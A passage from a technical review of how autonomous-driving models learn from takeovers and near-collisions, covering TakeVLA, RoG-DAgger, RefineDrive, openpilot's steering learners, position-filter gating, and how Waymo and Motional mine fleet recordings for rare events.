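TakeVLA also uses the second before the takeover. The expert wasn't driving then, so there is no action to copy. Gao and colleagues instead label those frames with a warning that fits the cause of the takeover, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The training loss is

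loss = language error + (1 − m) × driving error

where m is 1 for frames from before a takeover and 0 for all others. The model therefore learns what it should have said in that second, and the link it has already learned between words and actions is meant to change how it drives.

In a further stage, the method reconstructs each takeover scene and has the model try eight responses. It simulates two seconds of each, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A response loses points for its distance from the expert's path and 30 points for each time step in which the car overlaps another road user. Training then makes the responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

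Gao and colleagues ran three rounds, each with about 50,000 new frames, and tested the resulting model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with 44 types of difficult situation. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and the share of routes completed in time without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision with road users ahead rose by 12%, while speed relative to other traffic hardly changed, so the model didn't gain this margin simply by driving more slowly.

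The table shows how much each part added in the first round.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLingo | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover frames | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| + clearer language labels | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| + the second before each takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| + reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

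Training on the takeover frames alone accounts for nearly all of the rise in success rate. The later additions changed the rate by less than one percentage point, or about one or two routes, which is too small a difference to rank them. Training on data from the second before each takeover mainly improved the safety margin.

### RoG-DAgger: checking the expert's answer

A failure is useful for training only if the developer can supply a better action. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the expert planner PDM-Lite could provide one. They used it to generate plans from moments in the two seconds before a crash, then simulated those plans. About 30% still led to a predicted collision, as did 43% of those generated in the final second. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and responds to danger mainly by braking, which can't prevent a collision if the car doesn't have time to stop.

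RoG-DAgger therefore simulates the expert's plan before using it. If braking isn't enough, it shifts the path sideways, away from the other road user, in steps of 20 centimetres up to 3 metres. Inside junctions, where stopping may be dangerous, it also tries half and a quarter of the current speed. It uses the first plan that avoids a collision and stays within the lane limits, or brakes fully if no plan does.

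The method collects data in two separate runs. In the first, SimLingo drives until it commits an infraction, and the method keeps the two seconds before and after. In the second, the expert takes over just before a collision becomes unavoidable, when it is less than a second away and a new path will prevent it but braking won't. The runs are separate because the takeovers would prevent failures that the first run needs to record.

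Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned SimLingo on about 51,000 of these samples, mixed with its original training data. They tested it on Bench2Drive, on the much longer routes of Longest6 v2, and on Fail2Drive, which includes scenarios unlike those in training.

| Test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| Bench2Drive | Success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
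| Longest6 v2 | Driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenarios | Driving score | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenarios | Success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, changed scenarios | Driving score | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Fail2Drive, changed scenarios | Success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The Bench2Drive comparison uses SimLingo's published scores, but Zhong and colleagues started from a version of SimLingo with a different language model. That version had a driving score of 86.6 and a success rate of 66.4%, so the training added 3.8 points to the driving score and 7.2 percentage points to the success rate.

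Most of that second gain depended on the moments before failure. Without them, the success rate was 68.0%. They made up 27% of the new data, so removing them also left fewer samples to learn from, but the success rate dropped much more than it did when any component in TakeVLA's table was removed.

The quality of the expert's actions used for training mattered as much. With PDM-Lite's unmodified plans and simpler takeover rules, training on failures left SimLingo's success rate almost unchanged, at 66.7%. SimLingo learned better from the modified expert, even though that expert successfully completed only 82% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 92% for PDM-Lite. One likely reason is that Zhong and colleagues hid everything outside SimLingo's field of view from the modified expert, so SimLingo could learn to choose the same actions from its own camera.

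### RefineDrive: the smallest correction that works

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real driving. The model plans the next four seconds from a recorded scene, and a simulator checks the plan. This is not a closed-loop test, because the model never receives new images showing the consequences of its plan.

RefineDrive runs the model on its training scenes and collects the plans that cause an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area. The simulator diagnoses each failure, including when a collision happens and which object is involved. RefineDrive then searches a bank of human paths for one that is safe in the current scene, starting with those most like the failed plan. The safe path may come from a different scene, so the simulator checks it again.

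The obvious alternative, copying what the human driver did in the same scene, can change the model's plan more than necessary. If the plan passes a parked car too closely and the human waited behind the car, copying the human would change the whole manoeuvre when a slightly wider path would be enough.

During training, the model receives the failed plan and learns to produce the diagnosis and the correction. In use, it goes straight from the scene to a plan. A final stage of trial-and-error training rewards each plan by

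reward = 2F + (1 − F/2) × S + F × P/4

where F is 1 if the plan is safe and 0 if it isn't, S measures the safety margin from 0 to 1, and P measures progress from 0 to 1. An unsafe plan can score at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

The table gives scores out of 100. The overall score also includes time to collision and comfort.

| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
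|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections: human's path in the same scene | 98.6 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.2 |
| Corrections: nearest safe path | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reward stage only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Nearest safe path, then reward stage | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The reward stage accounts for most of the overall gain, but by itself it made the collision score worse than the original model's. Adding the corrections restored the collision score but reduced progress somewhat. The finished model's collision score is therefore only 0.1 points better than the original's, and most of its improvement comes from staying on the road and making more progress, which the overall score alone doesn't show.

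### Filtering by usefulness

These methods also discard data, but they select samples by what the model can learn from them. RoG-DAgger keeps a sample if the model's target speed differs from the expert's by more than 0.5 metres per second, if their steering differs by at least 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or if the car is going more than 10% faster than its target speed. It drops events in which the car barely moves, such as waiting in a queue.

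A rule that skips large errors does nearly the opposite. The table compares the two approaches on hypothetical moments, assuming the error rule skips speed differences above 5 metres per second.

| Moment | Model's target speed | Correct speed in the record | Skip large errors | Keep disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cruising | 15.0 m/s | 14.9 m/s | Used | Dropped |
| Slowing a little late | 12 m/s | 10 m/s | Used | Used |
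| Emergency stop | 12 m/s | 0 m/s | Skipped | Used |
| Faulty sensor reports an obstacle | 12 m/s | 0 m/s | Skipped | Used |

Keeping disagreements retains the emergency stop but also the fault. This does no harm in CARLA, because the expert gets its information from the simulator and the case in the last row can't occur. On a real vehicle, a developer would have to check that the record is correct before training on a large disagreement.

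RoG-DAgger and RefineDrive also filter data by what the camera can show. RoG-DAgger drops the moments before a collision if the other road user is out of view, and RefineDrive drops a collision if it can't reliably locate the object in the image. It makes sense to treat these moments like the questions that Karamcheti and colleagues' models couldn't learn, leaving them out of the current training but quarantining the recordings. Quarantine is especially important for RefineDrive, because its rule might drop a collision with a half-hidden pedestrian.

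Data from human takeovers on real vehicles needs another kind of check, because the driver may intervene late or respond badly. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a method that learns offline from such takeovers. It scores alternative paths for the moments before the driver intervened, and replaces the recorded path only if an alternative scores sufficiently higher. The threshold applies to the quality of the correction, so a very unusual event can still pass the check.

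### The missing comparison with exclusion

TakeVLA, RoG-DAgger and RefineDrive don't directly compare an outlier filter with training on the cases it would exclude. They mainly compare a model given extra training on failures with the same model without it. The closest test is a version of RoG-DAgger that leaves out the moments before failure, but it excludes data based on when they occurred, whereas an outlier filter excludes data based on the size of the error.

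The experiments are also biased towards including outliers, because simulated recordings contain no broken sensors or planted data and so give a filter little to protect against. A fairer test would add realistic faults to a set of takeovers and train copies of one model on it for the same number of steps, each with an exclusion threshold, clipping or no protection. It would then compare the copies in closed loop on near-collisions absent from their training data.

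Even that would apply only to offline retraining, because a vehicle that updates on a near-collision as it happens can't simulate a correction or test the result first.

### Too many rare cases

A model trained only on failures would learn from an unrepresentative sample of driving. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the share of training samples that came from takeovers. The results were best at 20%, with a driving score of 87.3, and got steadily worse as the share rose. They were worst at 100%, when the training data included no ordinary driving.

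Even a 20% share of the training samples heavily overrepresents failures. The first round had about 50,000 takeover frames and 3.1 million ordinary ones, so the average takeover frame appeared in training about 15 times as often as the average ordinary frame.

Suppose a car edging out of a side road appears in half of the dangerous moments and 1% of the harmless ones. If one moment in 10,000 on the road is dangerous, about 0.5% of the moments with such a car are dangerous. If a fifth of the training data is dangerous, that share rises to 93% in training, and a model that learned this rate would brake for almost every car edging out. Some extra caution is reasonable, because a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary slowdown, but needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

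The decline above 20% could come from this distortion or from the model forgetting what it had learned from ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues' test doesn't separate the two. The best share probably also depends on the method, since Zhong and colleagues used three new samples for every old one and still improved SimLingo. The model's driving score on familiar Fail2Drive scenarios fell, possibly because of that high ratio, though its success rate there rose slightly.

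### What fine-tuned driving models forget

Many driving models now start from a general model trained on images and text, partly because it may recognise things that driving data rarely contain. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured how much of that knowledge survives fine-tuning on driving data. They scored scenes by how rare their contents were, giving each element e a rarity of

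r(e) = log[(N + α)/(nₑ + α)]

where N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents extreme values. After adjusting for scenes with long lists of objects and checking the highest-ranked ones by hand, they kept 1,000 images as a test set.

They asked each model to name the important objects in every image. A language model then gave each object 1 point if the answer clearly identified it, 0.5 if it did so vaguely and 0 if it didn't. The average is the model's recall, and

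knowledge retention rate = recall after fine-tuning / recall before fine-tuning

All nine published driving models with a known starting point had lost knowledge by this measure. Their retention ranged from about 30% to 75%. The table includes two of them and three ways of fine-tuning the same general model, Qwen2.5VL-3B.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 75% |
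| Mini-Intern-DriveLM | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, all parameters | 36.8 | 23.6 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, small add-on (LoRA) | 36.8 | 23.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, Mao and colleagues' method | 36.8 | 29.0 | 79% |

LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, yet the model lost about as much as with full fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues' method chooses among several add-ons according to the scene and the question. With this method, the model retained more and scored higher on traffic questions (41.0, against 35.4 with full fine-tuning). Models trained on several sources of driving data generally retained more than those trained on one.

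Recall here measures which objects a model mentions in a written answer, not whether it sees or avoids them. Fine-tuning could teach a model to mention only what affects its next action, which would lower its recall even if it still recognised the rest. However, Mao and colleagues show a case in which ReCogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its starting model had recognised, and then planned an unsafe path. This makes real forgetting plausible, but the retention rates don't measure how often it affects driving.

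The finding matters for failure training, which also relies on fine-tuning. A model could learn to avoid the collisions in its takeover data but become worse at recognising a rare obstacle missing from that data. TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger mix in original driving data to limit forgetting, but this can't fully protect knowledge that the model gained from earlier general training.

### A fine-tuned model that failed its closed-loop test

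In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on a real vehicle. They fitted an electric van with three cameras and looked for a public driving model that could control it. One candidate, LTF, completed all five trips on a 143-metre route with a right turn.

The researchers then fine-tuned LTF on about 22 minutes of a safety driver driving on local roads (2,667 samples at two per second). This was ordinary driving, not takeovers. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance between LTF's planned positions and the driver's actual ones on driving held out from training.

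Huang and colleagues also monitored how much the plan changes when the image gets darker or more compressed, and how much it changes when a plain grey picture replaces the image, which shows whether the model still relies on its cameras. An error score can miss both problems. In an earlier experiment, fine-tuning a related model on 1,000 frames reduced its prediction error but made it 2.4 times as sensitive to darkening and 3.4 times as sensitive to compression. Neither monitor raised an alarm for LTF.

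The fine-tuned model then drove the route with a safety driver at the controls and a speed limit of 4 metres a second (9 mph). On both trips it drifted out of its lane about halfway along, and the safety driver took over. Huang and colleagues withheld the model.

| Version of LTF | Trips completed | Distance at takeover | Median age of plan | Steering rate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
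| Original | 5 of 5 | – | 0.80 s | 25°/s |
| Fine-tuned | 0 of 2 | 70.8 m, 73.2 m | 0.83 s | 22°/s |
| Original, plans delayed by 1 second | 3 of 3 | – | 2.34 s | 40°/s |
| Original, side cameras blacked out | 0 of 2 | 46.2 m, 48.0 m | 0.82 s | 26°/s |

Slow computing can't explain the failure, because the original model completed the route with plans nearly three times as old. The fine-tuned model didn't steer more abruptly either. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the fine-tuned model made only two trips. If two failures were distributed at random among the two models' seven trips, the probability that both would occur on the fine-tuned model's trips is 1 in 21. The takeovers were also less than 3 metres apart, which suggests a consistent error.

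The offline score couldn't show such an error because each test plan started from where the human driver had put the van, so the error never built up from one plan to the next. Suppose the model steers slightly to the left, moving the van sideways by 5 centimetres a second. Over a four-second plan, this adds about 10 centimetres to the average error, and a better prediction of the driver's speed could easily outweigh it.

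When the model is driving, each plan starts from where the last one left the van. After 15 seconds, or 60 metres at 4 metres a second, the van is 75 centimetres to the left, which is enough to take a van 2 metres wide from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane to its edge. A good model would steer back, but a careful human driver provides few examples of returning from the edge of a lane. The expert recoveries in TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger are meant to supply such examples.

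The trips with the side cameras blacked out also show that a model can do well on recorded data and still drive badly. On a recording of a human-driven trip, half of the plans made without the side cameras stayed within 0.77 metres of the van's actual path, but the van left its lane in both closed-loop trips. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a model that looked good on recorded data rolled the car over when it took control.

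A short closed-loop test mainly catches models that fail often. Five successes out of five are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Passing also gives little evidence of how a model handles near-collisions, which a quiet 143-metre route will seldom contain. To test those, a developer would have to recreate them in a simulator or on a closed track, which requires having kept the recordings.

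## Deployed software: what driving systems reject and what fleets record

openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, adjusts its model of a car's steering as the car drives, and anyone can read the code that decides which observations it learns from. The code mostly tests whether the driving conditions suit the model, rather than how far an observation lies from its prediction. Position filters do test the prediction error, and in one documented case the test shut out the readings the filter needed. Meanwhile, companies that retrain models offline search their fleets' recordings for unusual moments.

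### How openpilot learns a car's steering

comma, the company behind openpilot, introduced a program called torqued in *openpilot 0.9.0*. It learns how sharply a car turns for a given steering command. comma had been using an average for each car model, but found that the right value also depends on the tyres, the road and the steering column, so torqued estimates it for each individual car. It fits a straight line:

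lateral acceleration = factor × steering command + offset

Lateral acceleration is the car's sideways acceleration, corrected for the sideways slope of the road. The steering command is a fraction of the maximum, from −1 to 1. torqued also estimates friction in the steering from the scatter of the points around the line.

Up to 20 times a second, torqued checks a new point and accepts it only if every condition in the table holds at that moment.

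| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| openpilot has been steering for the past 2 seconds | The driver's own steering |
| The driver hasn't overridden it in that time | Takeovers |
| Speed above 15 m/s (34 mph) | Slow traffic and most city driving |
| Steering command between 2% and 50% of the maximum | Driving almost straight, and hard steering |
| Lateral acceleration of at most 1 m/s² | Sharp curves and swerves |

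These values come from a published version of torqued that assumes a fixed steering delay for each car model. Since *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the software has used a delay it estimates as the car drives, so other values may have changed too.

A smooth lane change of 3.5 metres over five seconds needs a peak lateral acceleration of about 0.9 m/s², which is within the acceleration limit, so torqued can learn from it. A swerve of the same width in two seconds needs about 5.5 m/s², so torqued excludes most of it. This exclusion does little harm, because torqued fits a straight line, which can't describe such a swerve. Lateral acceleration rises almost in proportion to steering torque in gentle driving, but not as the tyres approach the limit of their grip.

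None of the conditions compares a new point with the current line, so torqued accepts a point that contradicts the line if the conditions are met. This avoids the problem of an error threshold that keeps rejecting data showing the model is wrong. But torqued also accepts faulty readings that fall within the limits.

The acceleration limit can also bias the fit, because it applies to the measured response, not the command. Suppose the true factor is 2, so a command of 0.45 produces 0.9 m/s² on average, and the readings vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.2. torqued drops readings above 1 and keeps the lower ones, which average about 0.8. The fitted line would be too shallow at firm commands. The size of this effect on a real car depends on how noisy the readings are.

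### How minimum counts protect less common steering

Most driving needs little steering. To keep points from firmer steering as well, torqued sorts its points into eight ranges of steering command, four in each direction, and stores up to 1,500 in each. A new point can displace only an older one in the same range, so hours of gentle driving can't push out the points from firmer steering. If torqued kept only its latest 12,000 points in a single store, ten minutes of gentle driving would push them out.

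torqued also waits until every range has a minimum number of points, and the total reaches 4,000, before it uses a new fit.

| Steering command | Minimum points in each direction | Shortest time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 500 | 25 seconds |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 500 | 25 seconds |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 300 | 15 seconds |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 100 | 5 seconds |

If a new car spends an hour on a straight motorway and collects only 60 points in one of the outer ranges, torqued keeps its starting values, no matter how many points it has collected from gentle steering.

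A minimum count guarantees that the data include firm steering, but not that it has much weight in the fit. torqued fits the line to 2,000 points drawn at random from the store. If the two outer ranges have 100 points each and the other six are full, only about 43 of the points drawn will come from the outer ranges. Points far from the centre have more influence on the slope of a line, so if every point were at the middle of its range, that 2% of the points would have about 11% of the influence.

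The counts protect uncommon but ordinary steering, and the acceleration limit excludes extreme manoeuvres. The two rules can conflict. If a car's factor is 3, a command above 0.33 produces more than 1 m/s², so only commands between 0.30 and 0.33 can regularly fill the outer range.

A motion model could use the same design to reserve storage for hard-braking data, so that data from steady cruising never displaced it. But the developer would have to choose the ranges in advance, and would also have to drop the requirement to fill every range, because most cars would go for months without an emergency stop.

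torqued also limits the result. It keeps the factor within 30% of the average for the car model, and friction within 50%. If the average factor is 2.0 and a new fit gives 3.0, torqued uses 2.6. The offset has no such limit in this version. The values that openpilot uses then move gradually towards the new fit, covering about a fifth of the distance in the first minute and slowing to about 5% a minute after roughly a quarter of an hour. A fault can therefore do only limited damage to the factor, and the driver has time to notice a change. The same limits would hold back a correct estimate for a car whose steering really was 40% more responsive than average.

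### A second learner with different rules

openpilot has another steering learner, paramsd, which estimates the steering ratio (how far the wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel), the stiffness of the tyres and any error in the measured steering angle. The table compares torqued with the version in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*.

| | torqued | paramsd |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Fits a line to stored points | Updates a Kalman filter with each reading |
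| Main exclusions | Overrides, speeds up to 15 m/s, lateral acceleration above 1 m/s² | Speeds below a minimum, steering angles of 45° or more, implausible turning rates |
| Protection for less common steering | Minimum counts in eight ranges | None |
| Limits on the result | Factor stays within 30% of the average | Result counts as invalid if the steering ratio is less than half or more than twice the standard value |
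| Kept for the next drive | Learned values and stored points | Steering ratio and angle error, but not tyre stiffness |

paramsd forgets tyre stiffness because of wet roads. A comment in the code explains that the estimate can fall in the wet and then be too low on the next drive. The developers had no way to detect this, so they reset the stiffness every time. paramsd can therefore adapt to an unusual condition but can't remember it, which is reasonable for a learner that would otherwise carry a rainy evening into a dry morning. A fleet that wanted to know how cars handle in the wet would have to store those drives separately.

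Another comment explains that bumping into a kerb at low speed can make the turning rate very high, which looks like a sensor fault. At normal speeds, paramsd compares the measured turning rate with its own estimate and marks the sensors as invalid if the two differ too much. It skips this test at low speed because of such bumps. The developers could make this exception only because they had thought of this harmless event beforehand.

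When paramsd has no valid estimate of the road's sideways slope, it replaces the invalid reading with a slope of zero and a large uncertainty of 10 degrees. The filter gives this substitute little weight, so learning can continue.

NVIDIA's DriveWorks software also limits calibration to suitable driving. According to *Operating Principle*, part of its documentation, a vehicle must drive faster than 10 metres a second and change lanes gradually before it can start calibrating its steering offset.

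### One program's exclusions are another's training data

torqued excludes driver overrides because the driver's hands change how the car responds to openpilot's command. But comma found those moments useful for driver monitoring. openpilot logs every time a driver intervenes, and comma used these logs to train a camera model that predicts whether the driver is about to intervene, as a sign of readiness to take over. If comma had deleted every moment that torqued rejects, it would have had no overrides to train on.

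comma also gives an example of a filter that was too strict in offline training. Its driving model predicts whether there is a car ahead, and the filter for that part of the training data ignored 78% of low-speed frames. In *openpilot 0.10*, comma reports loosening the filter so that it ignored 52%, which more than doubled the share of low-speed frames in use, from 22% to 48%. comma's release notes claim a significant improvement in detecting stopped cars, especially when approaching slowly, and describe tests on 25 simulated approaches as well as on real recordings. They give no detection rates, but the direction of the result makes sense, since a filter that removes most stop-and-go traffic leaves a model with few stopped cars to learn from.

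The same release shows a cautious way to introduce an online learner. The previous version of openpilot ran the learner in shadow mode, estimating each car's steering delay without using the result. comma let the estimates affect the steering only after checking those from the fleet. Shadow mode can reveal unstable or implausible estimates, but it can't show what happens when the car acts on them.

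### The gate in a position filter

A position filter predicts where a vehicle is from its wheel speeds and motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with satellite fixes. Before using a fix, a filter with a gate calculates

score = (measured position − predicted position)² / S

where S is the predicted variance of the difference. S combines the uncertainty in the filter's estimate with the noise it expects in the fix. If S is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the score follows a chi-square distribution, and 95% of good fixes score below 3.84. The filter rejects any fix above that limit.

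Suppose a fix lies 4 metres from the prediction. If S is 1 m², the score is 16 and the filter rejects the fix. If S is 5 m², the score is 3.2 and the filter accepts it. The filter accepts differences up to 1.96 × √S, or about 2.0 metres in the first case and 4.4 metres in the second. For a position in two dimensions, the same calculation uses both coordinates, and the 95% limit on the score is 5.99.

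A gate works only as well as the estimate of S. If the estimate is too small, the filter rejects good fixes. Even when it is right, a 95% gate rejects one good fix in 20, which is 180 an hour at one fix a second.

The assumption of normally distributed errors often fails outdoors. *Has anyone tried conformal prediction for sensor gating in a nav stack?*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, gives as examples satellite signals that bounce off buildings or pass through trees. One proposal is to keep the score but set the limit from recent data. If 95% of recent scores were below 9, the limit would be 9 instead of 3.84. This method, conformal prediction, doesn't require a normal distribution but requires the next readings to resemble the recent ones. A contributor points out that errors in successive fixes become correlated when the gate matters most, such as near buildings. Five rejections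 in a row are then much less surprising than if the errors were independent.

### How FusionCore rejected good fixes

FusionCore is open-source software that combines readings from a robot's position sensors. In *Analysis on FusionCore vs robot_localization* (2026), its developer compared it with an older program on six recordings from NCLT, a University of Michigan dataset. FusionCore did better on five and worse on one from November 2012, in which the satellite fixes were poor for long periods.

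FusionCore's gate rejected some of the poor fixes, which set off the kind of cascade Shankar and colleagues describe. The estimated position drifted, and the filter kept rejecting the fixes it needed to recover. The older program, robot_localization, accepted every fix in this test. Noisy fixes shifted its estimate, but it recovered as soon as the signal improved.

For example, suppose the estimate drifts by 0.3 metres a second without a fix, while S starts at 1 m² and grows by 0.02 m² a second. After ten seconds of bad fixes, the estimate is 3 metres off, but the gate accepts differences of only 2.1 metres, so it would reject even a perfect fix. After a minute, the estimate is 18 metres off and the limit is only 2.9 metres.

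FusionCore's developer added a rule for repeated rejections. After a set number in a row, the filter makes its position uncertainty grow faster, which increases S and widens the gate. Once it accepts a fix, it returns to the normal setting. In the example, if S starts growing by 1 m² per second after ten seconds, the limit reaches 4.0 metres three seconds later, when the estimate is 3.9 metres off, so a good fix can pass.

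On the November recording, this repair reduced the error from 61.4 metres to 28.7, but the program without a gate still did better. The developer concludes that a gate helps when satellite signals drop out briefly, as in tunnels, and that accepting every fix is probably safer when the fixes are always mediocre. The developer was testing their own software, and the repair's reported gain comes from a single recording. However, they published the settings and results, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure.

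FusionCore corrects a position estimate, which recovers from errors differently than a learned model does. A satellite fix measures position directly, so one good fix can remove much of the error, but no single observation measures all the parameters of a motion model. If a widened gate lets faulty data through, the model may keep making bad predictions after the sensor has recovered. FusionCore's repair therefore isn't evidence that a motion model could safely accept large errors after a run of rejections.

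The treatment of uncertainty does carry over. After a learner rejects several observations in a row, there is less reason to trust its model, so its stated uncertainty should grow, which doesn't happen in Abuduweili and Liu's method. But letting it grow is also risky. paramsd's developers stop its uncertainty from rising on long straight roads because they found that the estimates would otherwise change too rapidly. A motion model may therefore need to let its uncertainty grow after rejections, but only up to a limit.

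A position filter can also discard a bad fix permanently with little loss, because a fix from ten minutes ago barely helps locate the vehicle now. Quarantining rejected data is more important for a motion model, because a rejected observation of a near-collision could still be useful years later.

### How Waymo and Motional search their recordings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare situations. Waymo first applied automatic rules to labels its software had already produced, such as the positions and predicted paths of road users. It used the rules to look for 11 categories of situation, including aggressive cut-ins, cyclists losing control and hazards such as debris or a flooded road. For some rare objects, it also searched the database with Gemini, Google's general AI model.

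In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, this search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of these, which left about 2,070 miles, or about one in every 3,100 of the original miles. At the US average, a vehicle is involved in a police-reported crash once every 301,000 miles, so most of these situations must fall well short of a crash.

The 30% measures how often the search's selections were correct, not how much it missed. If one in 10,000 of the remaining miles also contained a rare situation, the search would have missed nearly 640 such miles, almost a quarter of the total. Misses are likely to be concentrated where the automatic labels fail, because a rule about pedestrians can't select a pedestrian the detector didn't find.

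Xu and colleagues don't treat what the vehicle did as the only correct answer, which matters for rare events because the recorded response may have been poor. Experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10 for each of the 479 segments in the validation set, and at least one path per segment had to score above 6. A model fine-tuned on the dataset scored 7.22 on a similar internal test, up from 7.14. The researchers present this small gain mainly as a check on their scoring method.

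In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-stage search on recordings from Motional, a robotaxi developer. They divided the recordings into 30-second clips, and a version of Gemini rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 using front-camera footage. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail situations. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, centred on the moment when the vehicle had to make a decision.

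The confirmation rate is much higher than Waymo's 30%, but this doesn't show that the search was better, because the two projects used different definitions and different data, and Motional's engineers had already filtered the recordings. A stricter cut-off would probably raise the confirmation rate but miss more events. The nuReasoning paper gives no results for clips that scored below 5.

Its selection rule could also exclude some of the most useful clips. An unusual person or object counts only if it changes how the vehicle drives, for example by making it brake or yield. This sensibly excludes a strange vehicle parked far from the road, but it could also exclude a clip in which the vehicle should have braked for a half-hidden pedestrian and didn't.

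Motional's Continuous Learning Framework could find such failures. By the company's account, developers search the fleet's logs for cases that its models handled badly, such as a jaywalking pedestrian close to the vehicle whose path the software predicted poorly. Human annotators label the bad detections, while a more accurate offline system can label the bad predictions automatically. Motional then retrains the models and tests them on both a dedicated pedestrian set and its overall dataset before putting them back in vehicles.

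Motional's search therefore looks for large errors, which an online filter would skip. However, this is the company's own account of its process, and it gives no figures for how many cases the search finds, how many are faults or how much retraining helps.

### Error, risk and novelty select different moments

A large prediction error is only a rough guide to danger. In *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Puphal, Ramtekkar and Nishimiya (2025) compared selection by error with selection by collision risk. Their error rule selects a road user who, after eight seconds, is more than 10 metres from the position predicted by assuming constant velocity. A car that decelerates at only 0.32 metres per second squared for those eight seconds meets this rule, even on an empty road.

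Their risk rule predicts a spread of possible positions for each road user and measures how much the spreads overlap:

collision probability = ∫ f₁(x) f₂(x) dx

Here f₁ and f₂ give the probability that each road user will be at position x. The method adds up this risk over the next eight seconds, giving less weight to later moments because the road users have more time to avoid a collision. A car following another too closely at a steady speed can have a high risk score and almost no prediction error.

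Among the 67.8 million road users in the data (some of them repeats), the risk rule selected more than 1.5 million that the error rule did not. Puphal and colleagues found even larger differences when they compared the risk rule with Waymo's markers of interesting road users, but Waymo doesn't publish the exact rules or thresholds behind those markers. The study shows that the rules select different situations, but it doesn't show which of them would improve a model most. The risk threshold was only one in a billion, so many of the selected situations were probably quite safe.

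Vehicles can also select data by novelty. A recording filter developed by Reis and colleagues keeps objects that differ from those the vehicle has already stored. They tested it on a public set of German traffic-sign images, repeating the images up to 16 times to imitate redundant driving data. On the original set, dropping 10% of the images raised a sign classifier's accuracy from 42% to 44%. With each image repeated eight times, the filter could discard over 90% of the data without reducing accuracy, but the classifier's performance collapsed when the filter discarded too much.

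In one run, the filter kept all of the first 78 images but none from image 52,984 onwards. This makes sense in a stream of repeated images. If the same happened on a road, a developer would need to check that the filter's definition of normal hadn't become too broad, because each novel image it stores can widen that definition.

The table separates published selection procedures from company claims and research prototypes.

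| Source | What selects a moment | Human check | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (Waymo) | Automatic rules and AI search | Kept 30% | Published procedure and one large count |
| Huang and colleagues (nuReasoning) | AI difficulty score | Confirmed 81.72% | Published procedure and confirmation rate |
| Motional | Poor detection or prediction | Labelling of bad detections | Company's description, without results |
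| Puphal and colleagues | Collision risk | None | Research on a public dataset |
| Reis and colleagues | Unfamiliar objects | None | Research prototype tested on traffic signs |

Waymo and Motional search data that their vehicles have already stored, so they can't find an event that a vehicle never recorded or has since deleted. openpilot lets drivers choose some of the data to keep. *openpilot 0.9.0* added an on-screen button that bookmarks a moment, and users can protect up to 10 drives from deletion, or 100 with a subscription. A driver can recognise a near-collision without any error threshold, but has to remember to save the drive afterwards.

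## Robotaxi recalls and other incident reports

When a robotaxi mishandles an uncommon situation, the company usually first keeps its vehicles away from similar situations, then changes the software weeks or months later. Recall filings from 2026 show this sequence at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The filings are good evidence of the consequences that mishandling uncommon situations can have, but neither company attributes a failure to filtered training data in them.

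Under US law, a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. NHTSA publishes the notice, called a Part 573 report, which contains the manufacturer's own account of events. Robotaxi companies own their vehicles and can change the software remotely, so these recalls don't involve sending cars to a workshop.

### Three recalls that began with a few events

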